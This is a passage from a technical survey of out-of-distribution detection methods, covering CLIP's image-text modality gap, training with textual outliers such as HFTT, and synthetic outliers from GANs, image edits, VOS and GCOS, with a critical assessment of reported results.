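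Zhang and colleagues found that the gap is nearly the same vector $g$ for every pair and is perpendicular to the directions in which images differ from one another. An image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$ then satisfy $x = y + g$. If a classifier trains on only one kind of input, $g$ is the same for all its training examples and can't help to tell classes apart. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, a linear classifier trained with a regularised squared loss gives $g$ no weight and so does equally well on the other kind of input.

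Real vectors fit these conditions only roughly. A linear classifier trained to find 80 kinds of object in MS-COCO photographs had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 67.9% on photographs and 54.3% on captions. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every caption, the score on captions rose to 61.7%. Some of the remaining difference may come from captions that leave out objects in the picture.

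The proof doesn't cover a mixture of normal images and outlier sentences, because the gap between image and text vectors then coincides exactly with the difference between normal data and outliers. An engineer can address this by subtracting the averages as Zhang and colleagues did, adding noise to the text vectors, or using text for the normal data as well.

Better models are unlikely to close the gap between image and text embeddings soon. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as the networks grow, but *GP-Adapter* (2026), a method for outlier detection, still shows images and texts in distinct clusters. The cause is also disputed. *Mind the Gap* attributed the gap to the two networks' random starting weights and a training loss that fails to correct it. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that the gap appears even when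 training starts without one, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

### Outlier exposure with sentences

Park, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*, were the first to try this form of outlier exposure. They leave CLIP unchanged and train one linear layer on top of it, which turns a CLIP vector into one logit per normal class. The loss is

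$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{normal images}}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big]+0.5\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{outlier texts}}\big[H(U;p(s))\big]$$

This is the loss of Hendrycks and colleagues with a text $s$ in place of the outlier image. Each batch contains 32 normal images and 32 texts, and the score at test time is the energy.

This classifier is a single linear layer, which limits the shortcut. Moving from an image to a text with the same content changes each logit by a fixed amount, whatever the content. Suppose a dog photograph gets logits of 5 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", and a truck photograph gets 0 and 5. If the gap lowers the "dog" logit by 5, a text about dogs gets 0 and 0, which is the uniform prediction that the loss rewards. But a text about trucks gets −5 and 5, which is more confident than before. The layer therefore can't flatten its predictions for all texts by detecting that they are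 texts. A network with more layers or a classifier with a reject class could.

Park and colleagues also add random noise with a variance of 0.016 to every entry of a text vector. In their appendix, this raises the average AUROC on ImageNet-1k from 83.3% to 85.5% and lowers FPR95 from 64.1% to 58.4%. (They count normal data as positive, so FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.) The noise has an average of zero, so it doesn't move the centre of the text region, although they describe it as a way to reduce the modality gap. If the vectors have length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.13 in any direction, compared with an offset of about 0.9 between the average image and the average text of a class. Even the noisy texts are therefore easy to separate from images. *COMET* (2026), a study of audio and text, cites a model that treats the mismatch between an image and its caption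 as a constant offset plus random noise. This suggests that subtracting averages removes the offset, while adding noise prepares the classifier for the random part.

### Class names instead of outlier images

Before writing new texts, Park and colleagues took four image datasets that could serve as training outliers and replaced the images with their class names, as in "a photo of bamboo forest". The normal data were twenty ImageNet classes, and the test outliers were ten other classes chosen to resemble them, with pairs such as dogs and wolves. These ten are a different set from the ImageNet-10 of Liznerski and colleagues. The image and text versions both used CLIP.

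| Source of training outliers | Images | Class names |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 95.96 | 97.23 |
| Places (scenes) | 97.53 | 97.37 |
| SUN (scenes) | 96.89 | 97.37 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 93.34 | 97.28 |

The values are AUROC in percent. Without outliers, the classifier reaches 96.27%. The image versions used 5,640 to 10,000 pictures, and the text versions used 47 to 110 names.

The choice of dataset matters much less for names than for images. The classifier does three points worse with iNaturalist images than with no outliers, while all four lists of names give almost the same result. But the names improve results by only about one point, and the benefit depends on the test. When Park and colleagues swapped the ten and the twenty classes, images averaged 98.2%, names 98.1%, and no outliers 97.9%. With a hundred ImageNet classes as normal data and Textures as the test outliers,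 names again did better than images, at about 97% compared with 94.6%.

They made the same swap in VOS, which models each class in the feature space as a bell-shaped cloud and samples artificial outliers from its edges. They estimated the clouds from class names, synonyms and short descriptions instead of images. Training on text was much faster and about as accurate, with an AUROC of 97.85% after 18 minutes, compared with 97.77% after almost four hours for images. When they cut the number of images so that training also took 18 minutes, AUROC fell to 91.65%.

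Park and colleagues attribute the results to texts lying closer to the normal data than outlier images do, which would make texts more informative about the boundary. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the vectors made with UMAP, which doesn't preserve distances reliably. The gap of 1.18 between an image and its own caption makes it doubtful that texts are closer in the original space.

### Words, descriptions and captions

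A list of class names from another dataset may have little to do with the normal data. Park and colleagues therefore use three methods to generate texts from the normal data.

- **Words.** CLIP's vector for a normal image goes into BERT, a language model that they trained to produce words from such vectors. They rank the words by similarity to the normal images, keep those in places 30 to 55, remove the class names, and put the rest into templates such as "a blurry photo of a {}". For warplanes, the results include "army" and "airport".
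- **Descriptions.** GPT-3 describes what each normal class looks like, and the class name is left out. For a Siamese cat this gives "a photo of blue eyes" and "a photo of short fur". There is no further filter, because CLIP matches these fragments to pictures that look nothing like Siamese cats.
- **Captions.** BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes normal images that are not in the test set. Park and colleagues keep 15% of the captions, selected by their Mahalanobis distance from the normal classes, with the aim of dropping those that fit the normal data too closely. (The formula as printed has a minus sign that would select the closest ones.)

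For ImageNet-1k this yields 1,393 words, 5,800 descriptions and 4,561 captions.

Many of these texts don't describe outliers. One caption, "a dog with its tongue out", fits thousands of ImageNet photographs but doesn't give the breed, and ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred breeds of dog. Training for a uniform prediction on such a text teaches the classifier to be confident only when the input contains evidence for a particular class.

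| Training outliers | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, original outlier exposure | 75.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| Images, DOE (best image method compared) | 86.0 | 76.3 | 83.1 | 88.9 | 83.5 |
| None, linear layer on CLIP | 74.0 | 63.9 | 41.7 | 27.3 | 51.7 |
| Words | 94.6 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| Descriptions | 94.3 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 70.7 | 83.6 |
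| Captions | 94.7 | 87.3 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 85.9 |

The values are AUROC in percent, with ImageNet-1k as the normal data. The average FPR95 is 73.8% for the original outlier exposure, 59.8% for DOE and 58.2% for captions.

Park and colleagues' comparison doesn't fairly support their conclusion that text outperforms images, because they copied the first two rows from an earlier paper that used convolutional networks without CLIP's pretraining. They include a row without outliers to show that CLIP alone doesn't explain the gain, and text outliers do raise the result greatly, from 51.7% to 85.9%. However, the 51.7% is due more to an unsuitable score than to the lack of outliers. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists 90.8% for MCM, which uses only the normal class names and no training, on the same four test sets with the same size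 of CLIP. Text outliers thus make up for most of what is lost by using the linear layer and its score, but the result is still below what CLIP achieves with MCM.

The results on hard outliers have the same weakness. With the ten ImageNet classes as normal data and the twenty similar ones as outliers, descriptions reach 99.0%, compared with 54.5% for outlier exposure with images and 60.4% for VOS. But VOS scored 97.8% on the same datasets when it used CLIP in the speed experiment, so almost all of the difference comes from CLIP. Even the best result is poor on the bird photographs of CUB, with half the species as normal data and the other half as outliers. Descriptions reach 72.3%, words 71.6%, captions 64.8% and outlier exposure with images 60.7%.

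### What makes a text a good outlier

From these results, Park and colleagues conclude that a textual outlier should lie near the boundary of the normal data, be descriptive, and reflect what the normal images look like. In their assessment, only captions meet all three criteria.

The first criterion has the best support. The average AUROC was 80.4% with words from places 1 to 25 of the ranking, 83.3% with places 30 to 55, and 83.2% with places 40 to 65. The closest words hurt performance, presumably because many of them correctly describe normal images. Beyond those words, the exact distance matters little.

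The evidence that more descriptive text helps is weaker. Descriptions beat single words on all three hard tests, but by less than a point each time, and they do worse than single words on ImageNet-1k. Captions did best on ImageNet-1k, which Park and colleagues attribute to the captions' visual content. But captions beat single words there by only 0.4 points, about the standard deviation of the caption results over five training runs, and they did worst of the text types on the bird test.

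They also compared captions with the vectors of the images themselves, selected by the same distance. Captions averaged 85.3% and image vectors 70.7%. These images are all normal, so training for a uniform prediction on them directly contradicts the classification loss. A caption that omits a dog's breed conflicts less with that loss. The experiment shows that captions can turn normal images into usable outliers, but it doesn't compare text with real outlier images.

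### Training on text alone

HFTT, the method in *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (Lee, Mok and colleagues, 2024), avoids the modality gap by using text for the normal data too. In other work on training with text, *TAP* (2023) trains ordinary image classifiers on class descriptions written by a language model, and *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) trains a classifier first on images and then on texts.

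Lee and colleagues justify the approach with a theorem. Let $u_+$ be the average vector of the outlier texts and $u_-$ that of the normal texts. The linear classifier that minimizes squared loss on the texts points in the direction $u_+-u_-$. They claim that this classifier also gives outlier images a positive score on average and normal images a negative one, provided that each group of texts is more similar to its own images than to the other group's.

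This condition does not guarantee that a threshold of zero will separate outlier images from normal ones. Suppose outlier images have an average similarity of 0.30 to the outlier texts and 0.20 to the normal texts, while normal images have 0.28 and 0.22. The condition holds, but the differences are 0.10 and 0.06, both positive, so a threshold of zero would reject both groups. The outlier images still score higher on average, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A user of such a detector should set its threshold with real images.

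#### How HFTT works

A linear classifier is too simple for most tasks. The thousand ImageNet classes are scattered among everything else that a photograph can show, so no flat boundary has all of them on one side. HFTT therefore keeps the vectors $t_1,\dots,t_K$ of the normal class names fixed and learns a few additional vectors $w_1,\dots,w_N$ to represent outliers. The probability that an input with vector $x$ is an outlier is

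$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_{j}e^{100\,x\cdot w_j}}{\sum_{i}e^{100\,x\cdot t_i}+\sum_{j}e^{100\,x\cdot w_j}}$$

This has the same form as the score that Fort and colleagues computed from outlier names, except that the outlier vectors are learned. Ten vectors are enough for ImageNet-1k, and using two thousand brings no real improvement.

To train them, the program

1. puts the normal class names into various templates, which gives the normal texts;
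2. draws random words from a list of about 370,000 English words and puts them into a sentence such as "This is a photo of a {}", to stand for all possible images;
3. lowers $p$ for the normal texts and raises it for the random ones;
4. updates only the vectors $w_j$.

With the default settings, the loss is

$$-\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{normal texts}}\ln\big(1-p(u)\big)\;-\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{random texts}}\beta(u)\,\ln p(u)$$

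The weight $\beta$ is proportional to $1-p(u)$, so a random text that the detector rates as 20% likely to be an outlier counts eight times as much as one rated 90%. This weighting concentrates training on texts close to the normal data, but it raises average AUROC over five test sets only from 88.19% to 88.30%.

Normal words can stay in the list. "Dog" may be drawn at random and treated as an outlier, but the thousand class names make up at most a fraction of a percent of the list and appear constantly among the normal texts. When Lee and colleagues removed synonyms of ImageNet classes, AUROC changed by 0.03 points. Training takes under two minutes on one graphics processor and uses only CLIP's output vectors, so it also works with a model whose weights are not public.

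*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) describes a closely related method that condenses the names of many outlier classes into a small set of outlier vectors and generates additional difficult ones.

#### Results on outliers

On the four ImageNet-1k test sets, HFTT averages 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for MCM in the same experiment. Its FPR95 is 33.3%, compared with 41.3% for MCM. The paper's main results leave out two stronger methods that are in its appendix, CLIPN (93.1%) and NegLabel (94.2%). NegLabel works without any training, by comparing each image with thousands of dictionary words chosen because they are unlike the normal classes. On NINCO, a set of difficult outliers for ImageNet, HFTT reaches only about 74.5%, compared with 72.0% for MCM.

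Lee and colleagues also tried other texts in HFTT, including the three kinds used by Park and colleagues, who belong to the same research group. Averaged over the four test sets and NINCO, random words gave 88.3%, the words selected by BERT 88.3%, descriptions 88.0% and captions 83.3%. Random words aren't especially close to the normal data and describe nothing in detail, yet they did as well as the best of the selected texts. The three criteria therefore don't carry over to this way of training. HFTT gives extra weight to texts near the boundary, which may make it unnecessary to select texts beforehand.

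#### Hateful images

HFTT needs no images of the content it detects, which is useful when collecting them would be harmful. Lee and colleagues tested it on 892 antisemitic and Islamophobic images, with 420 hateful phrases as the texts. In HFTT's terms, the hateful content is the normal data and harmless images are the outliers.

Over five sets of harmless images, HFTT has an average AUROC of 99.0% and NegLabel 98.8%. At a threshold that catches 95% of the hateful images, HFTT wrongly flags 2.3% of the harmless ones and NegLabel 4.5%. (These averages use all five sets; the printed averages for HFTT omit NINCO.) MCM does far worse, at 77%.

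The harmless images in the test were plants, animals, scenery, textures and the assorted objects of NINCO. The test had no set of harmless images on the same subjects as the hateful ones, so it shows that HFTT can separate hateful images from unrelated ones but gives little evidence about whether it recognises hate. A filter for uploaded pictures has a harder task, because it must accept a photograph of a mosque or a news picture of a synagogue and reject a hateful caricature.

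The same caution applies to a medical test that used photographs of seven skin diseases as normal data. HFTT reached 97.1% and 98.4% on two sets of outliers when a language model had added descriptions to the disease names, compared with 94.1% and 94.9% for NegLabel. But the outliers were largely microscope images of tissue, which look nothing like skin photographs and are easier to detect than an unknown skin disease would be.

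### What text leaves out

A text can convey only the features that its author describes and that CLIP's text and image encoders represent in the same way. Zhang and colleagues say that texture and the orientation of objects are hard to describe. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HFTT can't do better than the model it is built on.

Park and colleagues found that image outliers did clearly better than text outliers only on Textures, with 88.9% for DOE and 77.8% for captions. Words can describe general kinds of surface, such as "braided", and much of the weakness of text outliers on Textures came from the model and the choice of texts. With a larger version of CLIP, captions reached 87.6%. In HFTT, replacing random words with captions from the web raised AUROC on Textures from 88.2% to 91.1%, but lowered it sharply on the other test sets.

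Factory defects are a harder case, and neither Park and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested them. A description such as "a photo of a screw with a damaged thread" helps only if its CLIP embedding differs from that of "a photo of a screw" in the same direction as the embeddings of photographs of damaged screws differ from those of intact ones. CLIP learned from web captions, which rarely mention such details. The nearest evidence is that CLIP scored near chance on MVTec-AD when given only the object's name, and fine-tuning with real photographs as outliers only partly fixed this.

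Sensor faults are an intermediate case, which Lee and colleagues tested by running HFTT on ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. AUROC was 92.8%, but at the usual threshold the detector accepted 42% of the damaged images. MCM reached 89.1% without outlier texts, so the detection probably relies mostly on damaged photographs matching every class name less well.

Some recent methods respond by using images again. SUPREME, introduced in *Mitigating the Modality Gap* (2025), supplements the text vector of each normal class with vectors from a few normal images. Hu and colleagues argue that text vectors are the wrong reference points for images. They prove that the best reference vector for a class is a weighted sum of image vectors, so some mismatch remains if a text vector has a component that no such sum can produce. But thousands of varied images may well span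 all of CLIP's few hundred dimensions. The guaranteed mismatch would then be zero, so the main support for their method comes from its results.

The method starts with text vectors for the normal classes and for 10,000 dictionary words, which represent outliers. As test images arrive, it adjusts the normal vectors when NegLabel puts the probability that an image is normal at 95% or more, and the outlier vectors when that probability is 5% or less. It does not use images with probabilities in between. On the four ImageNet-1k test sets, this raises AUROC from 94.2% for NegLabel to 97.8%. On Textures, the share of outliers accepted as normal falls from 43.6% to 17.1%. On near outliers from a version of the OpenOOD benchmark, AUROC rises from 75.2% to 85.8%.

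The method needs no collected or labelled outliers, and Hu and colleagues describe it as free of training data, but its improvement comes from real outlier images in the test stream. The text only helps to identify those images. In a factory where one screw in ten thousand is defective, the test stream would contain few outliers to learn from, and NegLabel would first have to recognise them with near certainty.

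## Outliers made from the normal data alone

Text outliers take almost no effort to collect, but a detector trained on them depends on CLIP. Engineers who have only normal images and a network trained from scratch can still make training outliers by altering either the images or the features that the network computes from them.

### Noise

The simplest way to alter normal images is to add noise. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2018 and used the noisy images as training outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

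As with uniform noise, the network can lower the outlier loss just by measuring grain, because every noisy copy has grain and no normal image does. Other ways of making outliers also leave traces, and the outliers are useful only if the network can't rely on those traces alone.

### A generator that aims for the edge

A year earlier, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), a different team from the one behind HFTT, had trained a network to produce outliers in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They started with an experiment on two classes of points in a plane, using 100 training outliers. When the outliers were scattered over a square with sides of 100, the classifier remained overconfident close to the two classes. When they came from a smaller square with sides of 40, the classifier was confident only on the classes themselves, even outside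 that square, where it had no training outliers. Lee and colleagues concluded that outliers near the edge of the normal data are the most useful, because training there affects everything beyond it.

To produce such outliers for images, they modified a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks. A generator $G$ turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to imitate the training images. Lee and colleagues added a term that depends on the classifier's prediction $p$:

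$$\min_G\max_D\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x'))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{normal}}\big[\ln D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\ln(1-D(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It equals $H(U;p)-\ln k$, so it is zero when the prediction is uniform. Apart from the constant, it is the outlier loss that Hendrycks and colleagues later adopted. This term pushes the generated images towards ones the classifier is unsure about, and the other two terms push them towards the normal data, so they should end up at the edge of the normal data.

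Each training step

1. updates the discriminator to tell normal images from generated ones;
2. updates the generator to fool the discriminator and to lower the divergence;
3. updates the classifier to label normal images correctly and to lower the divergence on generated ones.

The generator and the classifier are therefore both trained to lower the same loss term. An image on which the classifier is wrongly confident raises the loss, so the generator learns to produce images that the classifier already treats as outliers. The loss does not reward the generator for finding the classifier's mistakes or for covering the whole edge.

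*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem even in two dimensions. After much tuning, the GAN produced points close to the normal data, but they covered only part of its edge and varied too little to improve detection. Lee and colleagues had shown a generator whose points followed the edge, but had paired it with a classifier already trained on outliers from the surrounding area.

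Lee and colleagues reported that GAN outliers gave large gains on images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, their CIFAR-10 classifier detected 39.1% of the indoor and outdoor scenes in LSUN, compared with 14.0% without outliers. With SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, as the normal data, the figure rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. GAN outliers also did better than real ones. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images as outliers lowered its AUROC on LSUN from 40.7% to 34.8%.

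However, the CIFAR-10 classifier was a very weak starting point, since its AUROC of 40.7% is worse than chance. Lee and colleagues also used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose the batch size, the learning rate and β, so their tuning used some information about the test outliers.

### The 2018 comparison with real outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues removed that advantage by running Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and testing one network on all the outlier datasets. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network with real outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

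| Normal data | Measure | No outliers | GAN outliers | GAN, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3 | 37.3 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 49.0 |

All values are percentages, and FPR95 counts outliers as positive.

On CIFAR-10, the GAN raised AUROC by 1.5 points but worsened FPR95 by five points. With GAN outliers, the detector ranked images better on average but had to flag more normal images to catch 95% of the outliers. The two measures can move in opposite directions because FPR95 depends on the outliers that look most normal to the detector.

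Real outliers added another 7.6 points of AUROC. The last column doesn't separate their effect from the GAN's, but the GAN probably contributed little to the 97.2%, because real outliers without a GAN raised a similar network to 97.8% in the main 2018 experiments.

The two teams compared generated outliers with very different real ones, which can explain why they seem to disagree about which are better. House numbers are a single narrow category, while 80 Million Tiny Images contains almost everything people photograph. Outliers from a GAN can therefore be better than house numbers and still much worse than 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't repeat the test on Tiny ImageNet or Places365, because GANs of this type couldn't reliably generate such images.

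### Cutting, pasting and shuffling

Editing a normal image is simpler than generating a new one, and it keeps the real colours and textures. CutPaste, a method for finding factory defects, cuts a rectangle out of a photograph of an intact object and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph. A network then learns to tell the edited photographs from the originals.

A pasted patch is a better substitute for a scratch than a random photograph, which a network can reject without learning the details of the product's surface. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only 1.6% of a 256 by 256 image, and the rest still shows the intact screw. To detect the patch, the network has to learn what the surface normally looks like at each point and pick out a small deviation, which it also has to do to find a scratch.

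The rectangular patch also leaves a trace, because it has straight edges that most scratches lack. A network that relies on those edges could miss a faded colour or a gradual bend. It is therefore important that the artificial defect resembles the real one, and an engineer who knows the likely defects can choose an edit to match them.

*TagFog* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) alters the whole image instead. It cuts each CIFAR image into 16 square tiles, and each larger ImageNet image into 64, and puts the tiles back in random order. Each jigsaw image keeps the original's local details, such as fur or wheels, but contains no complete cat or truck. The classifier learns these images as an extra class alongside the normal ones.

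Chen and colleagues expected this to stop the classifier from relying on backgrounds. A tile of grass appears in both the original and the jigsaw image, so the classifier can't use grass to tell them apart and has to use the object.

The full TagFog method also trains the network to match CLIP's text vectors for class descriptions written by ChatGPT, so its main results don't measure the effect of the jigsaw images. Chen and colleagues also tested each part separately:

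| Training | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, no text | 87.43 | 63.06 | 92.12 | 39.85 |
| Jigsaw outliers only | 89.17 | 48.97 | 93.42 | 37.28 |
| Class descriptions only | 88.38 | 53.65 | 93.78 | 32.89 |
| Full method | 90.47 | 44.33 | 94.67 | 29.50 |

All values are percentages, and FPR95 counts normal data as positive. ImageNet-100 is a selection of a hundred ImageNet classes.

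Jigsaw outliers, unlike noise, helped on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 they account for more than half of the full method's gain in AUROC. The classifier evidently learned something more useful than just how to spot the seams between the tiles, which could have served as a shortcut, as the grain did with noise. The test outliers were mostly scenes, textures and house numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether jigsaw images help with near outliers.

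Shuffling the parts of an image produces a useful outlier only if their arrangement matters. A photograph of leather still looks like leather after its tiles are shuffled, so the result would be nearly normal. For such surfaces, pasting in a patch of a different colour or texture is more suitable.

### Virtual Outlier Synthesis

An engineer can avoid traces in the pixels by not making images at all. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, creates outliers as feature vectors, at the point just before the classifier's final layer. During training, the program

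1. stores the feature vectors of recent normal images, sorted by class;
2. computes the mean of each class and the covariance, which together define a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud around the mean;
3. draws vectors from these Gaussians and keeps those in regions of low density, at the outer edge of a cloud;
4. feeds the kept vectors through the final layer and computes their energy;
5. trains the network to distinguish these energies from those of normal images, while it also learns to classify.

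The loss in step 5 is binary cross-entropy on the energy $E$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{normal}}\big[-\ln\sigma(\phi(E(z)))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\text{virtual}}\big[-\ln\big(1-\sigma(\phi(E(v)))\big)\big]$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and φ is a small learned function that converts an energy into a logit for "normal". Training φ sets the boundary, whereas Liu and colleagues had to choose two fixed energy levels for their outlier loss.

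VOS performed well in object detection, where a network has to locate objects in a photograph as well as name them. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) report results for a detector trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled objects, and tested on outliers from two other photograph collections. When the detector was trained without outliers, the energy score gave an AUROC of 83.7% on one collection and 83.0% on the other. Training with VOS raised these to 88.7% and 85.2%, while training with GAN outliers left them almost unchanged, at 83.7% and 82.7%.

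The method assumes that a Gaussian describes each class well. If a class forms a long curved band, the edge of the Gaussian may fall inside the band, and the network then learns to reject normal images. Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS), from 2023, drops this assumption. It uses rejection sampling, which generates candidate vectors and discards the unsuitable ones, so the outliers can follow a class of any shape.

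One or two normal images per class are too few to estimate how that class's features are distributed. *CLIP-Driven Outliers Synthesis for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes background features and mixes the remaining features from two normal classes, as in $\lambda v_{\text{cat}}+(1-\lambda)v_{\text{truck}}$. It then trains CLIP to match the mixtures with a prompt for "unknown". These outliers lie between classes, whereas VOS can also place outliers on the side of a class that faces away from the others.

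### Geometrically constrained synthesis

Karzanov and Detyniecki's method, GCOS, chooses an outlier's direction from the class mean separately from its distance. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features of a class vary most, and treats the leading directions that together explain 90% of the variance as normal variation. GCOS then starts at the class mean and moves along one of the remaining directions, in which normal images hardly differ.

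To set the outlier's distance, the program sets some normal images aside and computes their Mahalanobis distances from the class. It then finds the points along the chosen direction that lie at the 95th and 99th percentiles of these distances, and places the outlier at random between them. An outlier much closer to the class would be impossible to separate from normal images, and one much farther away would be too easy to separate.

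Between 1% and 5% of the held-out normal images are at least as far from the class as such an outlier, so distance alone doesn't make it unusual. Suppose there are 128 features and the class is exactly Gaussian. A typical normal image deviates by about one standard deviation in each of the 128 directions, so the squared deviations add up to about 128, and the 95th percentile of this sum is about 155. GCOS reaches 155 in a single direction, with a deviation of about 12.5 standard deviations, which practically never happens in a normal image.

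The outlier loss is a margin loss on pairs of a normal image and a synthetic outlier. It is zero when the outlier's energy exceeds the normal image's by a margin computed from the spread of the scores in each batch.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested it mainly on near outliers:

| Normal data | Outliers | No outliers in training | VOS | GCOS | GCOS, mean of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each in its own colour | Digits in swapped colours | 85.60 | 94.71 | 99.50 | 92.90 |
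| Ten dog breeds | Five other breeds | 88.35 | 99.25 | 99.55 | 97.39 |
| Seven intact products from MVTec-AD | The same products with defects | 94.86 | 80.37 | 95.61 | 98.71 |
| Retinas graded for diabetic damage | Retinas with other diseases | 69.74 | 70.52 | 79.23 | 76.60 |

The values are AUROC in percent.

Five-run results in an appendix weaken GCOS's comparison with VOS. GCOS averages 91.4% across the four tests, down from 93.5% in the main results, and its five-run means on the digits and the dogs are below the single VOS results. On the dogs, its FPR95 (with normal data as positive) rises from 0% to 24%. The dog test is also small. It has 100 normal photographs, and the FPR95 values in the main results for VOS, GCOS and the plain classifier are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a test with only twenty outliers.

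GCOS still beats training without outliers on all four tests, by 4 to 9 points. On the factory defects, VOS lowers AUROC by 14 points, while GCOS raises it. The size of GCOS's gain there is uncertain because the five-run mean is about ten standard deviations above the main result, so the gap between the two experiments must come from something other than chance.

These MVTec-AD figures aren't comparable with the 70.1% that HSC reached with random photographs. Karzanov and Detyniecki trained one classifier to tell seven products apart and pooled the defects of all seven, while Liznerski and colleagues trained a separate detector for each product. The classifier reached 94.9% even without outliers.

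GCOS does not need an image generator, such as the diffusion models that some recent methods use, but it takes longer as the number of classes grows. Making the outliers for one training batch takes 0.04 seconds with ten classes, 0.4 seconds with a hundred and almost 4 seconds with a thousand.

### Whether the effect reaches far outliers

All these methods except shuffling place outliers close to the normal data. This can tighten the boundary there, but it provides no examples of outliers farther away. The theorem of Steinwart and colleagues gives no guarantee for regions without training outliers, so the methods depend on the assumption that low confidence at the edge of the normal data spreads outwards, which Lee and colleagues drew from their two-dimensional experiment.

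When Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with training outliers placed close to the two classes, the assumption failed. The classifier was highly confident on many test points far from the normal data. Lee and colleagues' outliers had filled a whole square, which may have constrained their classifier in more directions.

The failure follows from how most networks compute. A network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, is made up of linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays within one piece, where every logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit then exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. Suppose there are only two classes, "dog" and "truck", and their logits start out equal. If the logit for "dog" rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the one for "truck" by 0.2, the gap is 1 after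 ten units and 5 after fifty, and the probability of "dog" rises from 73% to more than 99% between those points. To prevent this, the fastest-growing logits would have to grow at exactly the same rate, which training near the edge doesn't enforce.

Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and no image is infinitely far away. Results on photographs are therefore needed to show how serious the problem is. Karzanov and Detyniecki give results for both CIFAR datasets:

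| Normal data | Test outliers | No outliers in training | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | – | 87.08 | 82.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (far) | 90.02 | 89.10 | 92.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures (far) | 85.35 | 88.34 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | – | 76.47 | 72.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (far) | 75.65 | 75.51 | 72.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures (far) | 76.35 | 74.53 | 76.79 |

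The values are AUROC in percent. All three methods use the energy score, and a dash marks a missing comparison.

Over the four far tests, VOS makes no difference on average and GCOS adds 1.2 points, much less than it adds on the dogs and the retinas. Chen and colleagues got a similar result for VOS with a different network and six sets of mostly far outliers. VOS raised AUROC from 92.1% to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 84.3% to 82.0% on CIFAR-100. Real outliers help far more on far outliers. In the 2018 experiments with CIFAR-10 as normal data, training with web photographs raised AUROC on Textures from 88.4% to 97.7%.

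The far results thus fit the expected limit, but only mildly. Synthetic features help little on far photographs, but they don't cause the widespread false confidence that Vernekar and colleagues found in two dimensions. The near results are less consistent. GCOS was designed for near outliers, yet it does worse than VOS by 4 to 5 points on both CIFAR pairs. Success on dog breeds therefore doesn't guarantee success on other near outliers.

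Vernekar and colleagues propose a reject class as a remedy. In two dimensions, a classifier with this class correctly rejected the distant test points, although its training outliers were all close to the normal data. The logit for "reject" grew fastest in the outward directions, so the classifier's confidence in rejection increased with distance. The method requires outliers on every side of the normal data, and Vernekar and colleagues suspect that Lee and colleagues got worse results with a reject class because the GAN's outliers left gaps. TagFog also trains an additional class, using jigsaw images, and improves detection of far outliers. But its outlier score uses only the logits of the normal classes, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare the additional class with a uniform target, so the gain may come from the jigsaw images themselves.

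## Outlier images generated by diffusion models

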